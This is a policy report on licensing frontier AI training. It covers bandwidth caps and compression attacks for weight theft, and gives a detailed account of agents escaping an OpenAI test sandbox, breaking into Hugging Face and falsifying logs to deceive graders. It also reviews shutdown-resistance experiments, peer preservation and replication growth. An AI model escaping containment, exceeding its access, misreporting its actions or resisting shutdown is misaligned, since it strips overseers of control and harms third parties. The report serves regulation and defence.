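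RAND's example for SL4 is far stricter. It would limit all output to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second. Sending the full file would take 20 years.

Compression weakens these figures considerably. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, noticed that a thief can compress a model much further than a company would, because the thief does not need to run the compressed version and can repair the damage with some additional training after the transfer. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

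The same method did worse on a 7-billion-parameter model. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, the model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. They projected this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked.

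| Bits per parameter | Size of the file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days | 2.9 years |
| 0.1 (projected) | 12.5 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 3 months |

A cap of 1 megabit per second therefore looks safe only if the thief sends the file uncompressed. RAND anticipated part of this problem and advised companies to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's actual size. It also warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities in some models. Compression helps a state more than it helps an escaping model, because the compressed weights need repair training. A state can do this in its own data center, whereas an escaping model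 would have to find the hardware and organize the training from outside, or manage with a damaged copy.

Smaller models are harder to protect with a bandwidth cap. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, which can already replicate, takes up 27 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and could be copied out in two and a half days at 1 megabit per second. An agent that could train a small imitation of itself inside the company's network might send that instead. The regulator should therefore base the cap on the smallest dangerous model the network could hold. No cap can protect the knowledge of how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says a person could pass on some of that knowledge in a brief conversation.

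### Bandwidth for customers

A company that serves customers must set its cap on outbound data higher than it would for security alone. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits, a day. Serving them takes an average of about 280 megabits per second, enough to send out the one-terabyte model in eight hours. If ten data centers shared the traffic equally, each could still send a full copy in just over three days.

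A thief could not use all of that capacity without interrupting the service. Brown and colleagues imagine one who has already broken into the server, opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the responses. They estimate the time this takes in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits each account receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of each response that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a probability p of noticing on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

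With the highest figures for the thief, 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each response, stealing a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters through text alone would take 6,000 days. Compressing the model to a thirty-second of its size would cut this to about 188 days. If p, the defender's daily chance of noticing the theft, is 0.1%, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. This result depends heavily on p, which is a guess. If p were 1%, the thief's chance with compression would be only 15%. The type of service matters as much as compression does. If each user also received one image a day, the thief could steal the compressed model in under four days.

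Companies can reduce the amount of data that has to leave their servers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing text before it is sent, since text usually compresses much better than weights. The most capable model could even run under a very low cap on outgoing data and answer short questions from a weaker model that writes the full response. Companies can also check that responses are what the model should have produced, which makes it harder to hide data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with a rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming request. An agent could then not start a transfer without an account or an accomplice on the outside.

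A training license could set a very low cap on the model's output rate, because a model in training has no customers. If 5,000 employees each read ten pages of its output a day, they would need about 14 kilobits per second, close to RAND's example for SL4. The regulator could reconsider the cap when the company applied to release the model.

### What an inspector can verify

Most of these conditions are easy to check. An inspector can send a dummy file through the capped connection and time the transfer, compare the register of copies with the machines in the building, and try to copy the weights with only one approval. RAND's SL4 includes two kinds of drill. In one, software inside the protected network keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address. In the other, a team starts at the server holding the weights and looks for ways out.

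The drill for agents would run the dummy-file test in a replica of the company's systems, giving the strongest model the same credentials as the research agents. Some drills should also ask the model to hide a flaw in code it submits, to test whether human reviewers notice. A pass would show only that this model did not find a way out in the time allowed, so the company would have to repeat the drill with each more capable checkpoint.

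It is much harder to show that the defenses would stop a state. No testing team has $1 billion and several years, so a team's failure to break in proves little about an attacker that has both. A record with no known breaches is not much better evidence, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND's experts also disagreed about what would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures could stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

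A license should list the controls it requires instead of demanding "SL4" or "SL5", because an inspector can check whether a company has installed a hardware cap, but nobody can confirm that the company would withstand a foreign intelligence service. The license can adapt existing wording. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that, until a standard for AI data centers exists, companies start from the strictest set of controls in the catalog published by NIST, the US standards agency. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as additions to the same catalog.

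The license could also require a hidden mark in the weights that identifies where and when a copy was stored. Brown and colleagues added one to a single layer of a model in a tenth of a second, and could still read it after further training. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Investigators who found an escaped copy could use the mark to tell which data center it had come from, though the mark would not prevent the escape.

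### Research speed and the choice of level

Security at the higher levels slows research. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need full access to the weights, which SL3 already forbids outside an isolated network. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limits on output would seriously harm legitimate work.

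Agents make the second dispute more pressing. An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces nearly 2 kilobits per second, so about seven of them would use up the SL4 allowance for the one-terabyte model. Compressing the text would allow more agents, but not the thousands a large developer might want to run. The developer could place the machines the agents work on inside the capped data center, but it would then depend on internal barriers to keep the agents away from the weights.

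Thiergart and colleagues suggest other savings, including removing the model's written reasoning from its responses before they leave the enclave. This could make the model harder to supervise, because a monitor may first see a plan to escape in that reasoning. If a company removes the reasoning, the license should require the monitor to run inside the enclave, where it can still read everything.

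SL5 would be the most burdensome level. Because each enclave occupies one facility, a company that trains a model across several data centers might have to carry updates between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make such training infeasible. They aim to make SL5 possible in 2028 or 2029, so requiring it today would effectively ban frontier training.

SL3's controls and the four conditions would be a reasonable minimum for a licensed run. SL4's isolated storage and exfiltration drills should apply once a model can complete the whole replication chain against undefended servers, which in practice means nearly every new frontier run. The rest of SL4, such as audits of all hardware and a security team of about 100 people, mainly defends against state attackers, and the license could give companies a fixed period to put it in place.

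Regulators will need to decide whether to require SL5 much earlier than they decide on the other security levels. The buildings and chips it requires take years to prepare, so a company cannot add them when a checkpoint crosses a threshold. A regulator that might want SL5 for the models of 2029 has to set construction requirements for the data centers that companies are planning now.

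## Containing and monitoring the environments where agents are tested

The replication tests that a license requires are themselves risky. To find out what a model can do, testers turn off the safeguards that normally block hacking, give the model a difficult target and let many agents work on it, sometimes for days. If the sandbox fails, the test can cause the kind of escape the license is meant to prevent. More frequent testing reveals new abilities sooner, but each test is another chance for an agent to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of this kind and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

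### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking skill. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's technical report identifies two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for the investigation.

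The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from an internal package server, which could fetch files from the internet. Many sandboxes shared this server. Agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on it, and then used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

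Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this behavior. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

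On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. By July 19, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

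OpenAI's report does not list copying model weights among the agents' actions. The incident was therefore neither self-exfiltration nor autonomous replication, although the agents completed several steps of the replication chain, including stealing credentials and taking control of outside machines.

### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date | Warning | Response |
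|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | Agents overloaded the package server, and staff found that they had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaw and resumed testing on July 7 |
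| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to the package server | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on July 12, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's systems, and the two companies connected the events on July 20 when they compared stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

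OpenAI then disabled ExploitGym, rebuilt the compromised systems and locked down the weights of the research model and related models. It reported that all of these models had been shut down by July 23, but found another checkpoint from the same family on July 29. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards, for its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported in late August that the company's largest planned run was still on hold.

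METR's investigation had limits that a license could remove. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information, and the two organizations agreed to limit it to seven questions. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the analysis, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR has separately called for independent investigations after such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would also examine whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the developer's fixes would work, and that they could take weeks or months. A regulator could make such investigations a license condition, with access that does not depend on the company's goodwill.

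### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, even though it knew they were dangerous. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Fifteen states have also jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

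OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. That description fits the technical details, since the agents used flaws that even the package server's developer did not know about. But when testing resumed on July 7, OpenAI had already found that agents had taken control of that server, so another escape was foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the route.

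The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's own alert came first and that it then contacted Hugging Face. Either way, the agents had been on the internet for more than a week by then.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Some evidence supports this claim. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's hacking tests, and METR notes that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards. A license condition would apply the same containment rules to every frontier developer before anyone was harmed, and a regulator would not have to prove that a particular escape was foreseeable.

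### Checking isolation before each run

The July sandbox had passed OpenAI's own validation. The weak point was a supporting service that agents were allowed to use, so an isolation check has to cover every service an agent can reach, directly or through another system. Before each high-risk run, the company could list those services and have a separate team, assisted by agents of its own, try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the sandbox. The run could not start if the attempt succeeded.

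Such a check can miss flaws, and the agents under test may be better at finding them than the team is. A license should therefore also require at least two independent barriers. OpenAI has since adopted this approach and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, but lets specific workflows use a service that stores copies of web pages.

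Stricter isolation makes testing slower and sometimes less realistic. OpenAI had provided the package server because many tasks require software that the sandbox does not contain. For most tests, the company could load the software beforehand and delete the sandbox afterward. The license should also require the company to isolate agents on separate tasks from one another, since METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

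The condition could also cover the tasks. A company should try to remove broken tasks before a test and let the agent report that a task is impossible without losing points. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Testers often leave these out to measure a model's full ability. But an instruction to stay inside the sandbox does not necessarily make an agent worse at the task, so the license could require one unless the company showed that it lowered the scores.

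### Credentials and logs

Test environments should not contain any password or key that works outside them. In July, many research workloads shared one credential for the package server, and agents used it to gain administrator access. The company can replace such credentials with ones that expire after a single run, and can plant fake ones that set off an alarm when an agent tries them. It can't remove the credentials that other people have left exposed on the internet, which is another reason to block internet access. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes these as old lessons of computer security, and the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

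Logs are reliable only if the agent cannot change them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries, apparently small tests by agents trying to deceive the automated grader. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. These statements are hard to reconcile because METR was working from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, though the two organizations may be describing different records. A regulator could avoid such disputes by requiring that every command and network connection also be recorded outside the sandbox.

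The logs should also be complete and give the exact time of each action. Many of METR's transcripts were missing some of an agent's activity, often because a sandbox had reset, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts also lacked these times, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. Under a license, the company could send a digital fingerprint of each log to an outside party every few minutes. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but investigators could use it to tell whether anyone had later altered the log.

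### Monitoring training as well as tests

Agents first used the package server to exchange messages in May, during training. Some of the models involved had earned training rewards for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and OpenAI found that this probing became more frequent during one training run. A rule that covered only formal capability tests would therefore not have applied when the problem began.

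OpenAI's main safeguard against such behavior is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads the agent's written reasoning and actions and flags signs of misconduct. Before the incident, this monitoring covered many of the company's frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company has since improved the monitors to recognize the kinds of behavior seen in this incident.

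Monitoring agents' reasoning depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend. In July they were often frank, and according to METR, even agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions showed no interest in hiding their reasoning. A later model may be less open, so a license should require monitors that watch network traffic and computer accounts as well as reasoning.

In August, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI then stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A license could make this monitoring a duty that the company could not relax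 without the regulator's consent.

### Who can stop a run

On June 27 OpenAI's staff knew that agents were scanning the internal network and using the package server to communicate, yet they let the test continue. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule is a good model for a license condition because staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they act.

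Half an hour may still be too long for some attacks. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets from one of its servers. On July 19, an agent gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines nearly four hours after the first alert. A license could require the system to cut a run's network connections automatically on a severe alert and let a person decide whether to end the run. A false alarm would then interrupt the run only briefly, which matters more for a large training run than for a test.

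The person on duty must have the authority to stop the run without asking the team that owns it, and should practice using it. OpenAI is building tools to end a test if nobody responds to an alert.

### When the regulator has to be told

Existing laws set quite different deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Rule | Deadline | Events relevant to an escape |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Loss of control or weight theft that causes death or injury; some deception that subverts the developer's controls |
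| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks and self-exfiltration involving the model |

New York's law sets a single deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

SB 53 probably would not have required a report in July. Nobody was hurt, and the clause on deception applies only if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI could have disputed whether either condition was met. The EU's wording fits the attack better, but the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. The internal research model was never on sale, so the duty to report might have covered only GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack.

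When the deadline starts matters more than how long it is. OpenAI went public within about two days of the July 19 alert, which would have satisfied all three rules. But one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission almost two months before the company went public. A license should require a short notice within 24 hours of the first evidence that an agent has crossed the boundary of its test, whether or not the agent has harmed anyone. Under that rule, the regulator would have heard from OpenAI in May, and the company could have sent a full explanation later.

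Companies should not have to report every blocked attempt individually, because the regulator would receive more reports than it could read. They could give monthly totals instead. Companies also need a reason to report candidly. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own published findings about its agents, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A license could penalize late or missing notices much more heavily than an escape that the company reported promptly, though it should not protect a company that ignored its own warnings.

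### Measuring containment

The regulator can measure monitoring coverage fairly easily by dividing the number of monitored runs by the total number of runs. The total should come from the records of the computers that carried out the runs, because a total from the monitoring system would leave out any run the system missed. The company should also report the share of computing time that was monitored, because a single long run with thousands of agents matters more than many short ones.

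Time to detection is also easy to calculate once investigators know when an incident began. In July, about 11.5 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. That alert came about 54 days after they first accessed the internet through the package server, on May 26. But a company can calculate this figure only for the incidents it finds, so its average can look excellent even if it misses others.

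Isolation tests can measure how well the sandbox holds or how the model behaves inside it. Anthropic placed Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's November 2026 article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that this happened in 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop from 39% shows that the models behave better under these conditions, but not that Anthropic's ordinary sandboxes would hold, and 3.1% is still high for a company that runs thousands of agents at once. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

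Incident counts are easy to misread because they depend on how much a company detects. Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 40 and detects 10%. The first reports 18 and the second reports 4, so the second looks safer despite having twice as many incidents. Counts also tend to rise when monitoring improves. OpenAI found much of the misconduct in its training runs only when it reviewed millions of records after the incident.

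A regulator can partly correct for this by having an outside team stage harmless violations without telling the people who monitor the runs. If the monitors catch 40 of 50, their detection rate is about 80%, and 12 real incidents on record would suggest a true total of about 15. That total is too low if real incidents are harder to notice than staged ones, which is likely when the agents are more capable than the people who design the exercise. A low detection rate should count as a breach of the license even if the company has never reported an escape.

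## Proving that a model can be shut down

A company that promises it can shut down a model after a serious alert may mean that it can halt every copy on the machines it controls, that the model will not interfere, or that someone can also halt copies running elsewhere. A license should treat these as separate claims, because a company could prove one even if the other two are false.

A drill can show whether a company can halt its own copies of a model. To find out whether the model interferes with a shutdown, testers have to give it an unfinished task and a chance to interfere, then send a stop order. The company can't halt copies running on systems it doesn't control, so the most useful evidence about those copies would come from exercises with cloud providers and network operators.

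A company's written rules are weak evidence that its models can be shut down, because a developer can write a rule without knowing whether its models will follow it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published rules and Microsoft's draft code both require that models never resist shutdown.

### Shutdown duties in two bills

California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down their models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. The version archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled, including unmodified copies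 and fine-tuned versions. Developers also had to describe when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The timing of SB 1047's shutdown duty would have suited a training license, but the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. If the weights escaped, the developer had 72 hours to report it, but the bill gave nobody a specific duty to stop the copy. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down a customer's resources, but only if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. An escaped copy on one rented processor would use far less. The bill also did not define "promptly" or require a drill.

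Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it could create a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). His objection was to the bill's scope and is a weak argument against an off switch for the models it did cover. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that California's current law gives officials no authority to interrupt a model during or after an incident.

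Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal version on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Under H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut the system down. The bill covers companies that offer a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million.

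The department could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage
- loss of control, which includes a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights

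The last item would let the department act on attempted self-exfiltration before any weights had left. Its order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could go as far as a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and confirm that it had complied, and the department would check this by audit, inspection or similar means. An appeal to the department would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations.

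The bill probably would not have covered the July attack. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. A license could avoid this dispute by covering tests explicitly. The bill also doesn't mention training runs, and the only inspection it requires comes after an emergency order, so a broken switch might go unnoticed until an emergency.

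In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before it lapses at the end of the session in January.

### How a shutdown drill would work

Companies can already withdraw a model from customers at short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But cutting off customers does not stop agents the company runs internally or copies in its test environments.

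A drill would begin with an inventory of every running copy, because a shutdown switch is no use for a copy that nobody has listed. OpenAI's shutdown after the July attack, for example, missed a checkpoint. The inventory should include training runs, fine-tuned versions, internal agents, test sandboxes and copies on cloud partners' servers. Inspectors can compare the company's list with its register of weights and with usage records from the processors.

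The regulator then sends a shutdown order without warning, sometimes at night or on a holiday. While a model is in training and has no customers, the drill can stop everything, though some hardware will sit idle and any unsaved work will be lost. For a model that customers already use, the company could stop one region at a time and move customers to an earlier version. The Kill Switch Act mentions such a transfer as one measure the rules might include.

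The switch should act on the machines directly, without the model's cooperation. Staff, or a simple program, would end the processes, revoke the agents' credentials and cut their network connections and, as a last resort, the power. If someone else owns the hardware, the company needs an arrangement with the owner. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a direct line to the cloud operator, who could then physically shut down the hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four vendors offered only part of what it counts as an off-switch. Its definition includes procedures for limiting access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and terminating the whole platform.

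The regulator measures the time from the shutdown order until the last copy stops. An average would be misleading, because if 9,999 copies stop within a minute and one runs for six hours, that copy has had six hours to escape. The company should also report how long its staff took to start acting, which is often most of the delay in a real emergency. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the decisive alert to begin stopping the tests.

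Next, inspectors check that no copy of the model is still running. They should look at power use, processor activity and network traffic, since the company's control panel may show only the copies the company knows about. They should check again an hour later, because the software that manages large clusters often restarts programs that have stopped. Before the drill, inspectors can also start 20 harmless copies under ordinary employee accounts and leave them off the inventory. If the company stops all 20, the inspectors can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 14% of similar copies.

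The drill ends with a safe restart. The company compares the weights with a stored digital fingerprint, saves the logs and deletes the old sandboxes, along with any messages or scheduled tasks that agents left in them. It then turns on the monitors first and the agents second. After a real emergency, the regulator would also have to approve the restart.

A developer can easily measure all of this on its own machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the AI systems remain in data centers. The main uncertainty is whether the inventory is complete.

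### Do models resist being stopped?

Palisade, the group behind the replication experiments, also ran the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance and began publishing its results in 2025. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

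Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. An instruction to comply with a shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

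Researchers at Google DeepMind went further and told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to run the command. Resistance disappeared, even when the models also learned that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad therefore doubts that the Palisade results are strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He adds that Palisade's experiment used one task, with no significant harm at stake, and that most of the resistance under clear instructions came from one model.

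Ambiguous instructions probably explain most of what happened. The models had a task to finish and were not clearly told whether the task or the shutdown took priority. But this is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because an agent will usually have an unfinished task when a stop order arrives, and nobody can write instructions in advance for every conflict. Grok 4 also kept resisting in most runs after a fairly plain instruction to comply.

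In the newer *ShutdownMod* experiment, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed one source of ambiguity, doubt about who sent the order. They replayed recordings of agents doing programming work and inserted a shutdown request partway through. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Seven models each received six versions of the request at ten points in 150 tasks or recorded sessions, 63,000 tests in total.

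Models failed to comply with stop requests in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repair tasks), 1.4% of tests on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). The table gives the Terminal-Bench 2 results. The middle column covers a smaller set of tests in which the stop request had no signature and the model had no way to check one. For the last column, the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or query result that the model read while working, so the model should have kept going.

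| Model | Did not comply, signed request | Did not comply, unsigned request | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

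Doubt about the sender seems to account for much of the non-compliance, since six of the seven models complied more often when they could check a signature. However, the models in those runs also received explicit instructions on how to stop, which may explain some of the improvement. Doubt also doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Some models explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished it. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a verified shutdown because its completed fix was still "unsubmitted".

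The fake requests show why a license shouldn't reward obedience alone. A company could bring non-compliance close to zero by training its model to stop whenever any text tells it to, but an attacker could then halt the company's security agents by adding a line to a file. Stop orders should therefore be signed, and the test should count both the real orders a model ignores and the fake ones it obeys.

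These tests are easy to repeat but cover only part of the problem. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models proposed, and a reply of "stop" does not show that a model's process has ended. They also did not test whether an agent would try to prevent the order from being sent, for instance by misleading its operator. A license test should put a replica of the stop mechanism within the agent's reach and count attempts to disable it. The pass mark can't be perfect compliance, because no finite test could establish it. Even a 0.3% failure rate would leave about three agents in a thousand still working after an order to stop, so the company needs a switch that works whether or not the model complies.

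Letting another AI model operate the switch would also be unwise. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating patterns in human data or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation would be a good reason to have a person or a simple program operate the switch instead.

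### How quickly the halt has to come

The chain of three transfers in the Palisade replication experiments took just under 54 minutes per copy. Suppose that an escaped agent and all of its copies each make one attempt in every period of that length, and that an attempt succeeds with probability p. Each period then multiplies the expected number of copies by 1 + p, so the expected number after k periods, including the original, is

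N = (1 + p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt | After 4 hours | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 490 | 120 million |
| 33% | 3.6 | 13 | 2,100 |
| 6% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The formula treats growth as continuous, so it counts all of the roughly 8.9 periods in eight hours. If the copies all worked in step, only eight rounds would be complete and the top row would show 256 instead of 490. The middle row uses the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B and the bottom row uses that of Qwen3.5-122B at its third hop, both without refusals. The results are averages, and at a 6% success rate there is about a 61% chance that the original's first eight attempts all fail.

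The calculation assumes an endless supply of vulnerable servers, no defenders, copies that never crash, and a p that stays constant even as the easy targets run out. The figure of 120 million is unrealistic as a forecast because an agent could not find nearly that many machines with suitable processors. The early figures are more useful because a small population is less likely to run out of targets.

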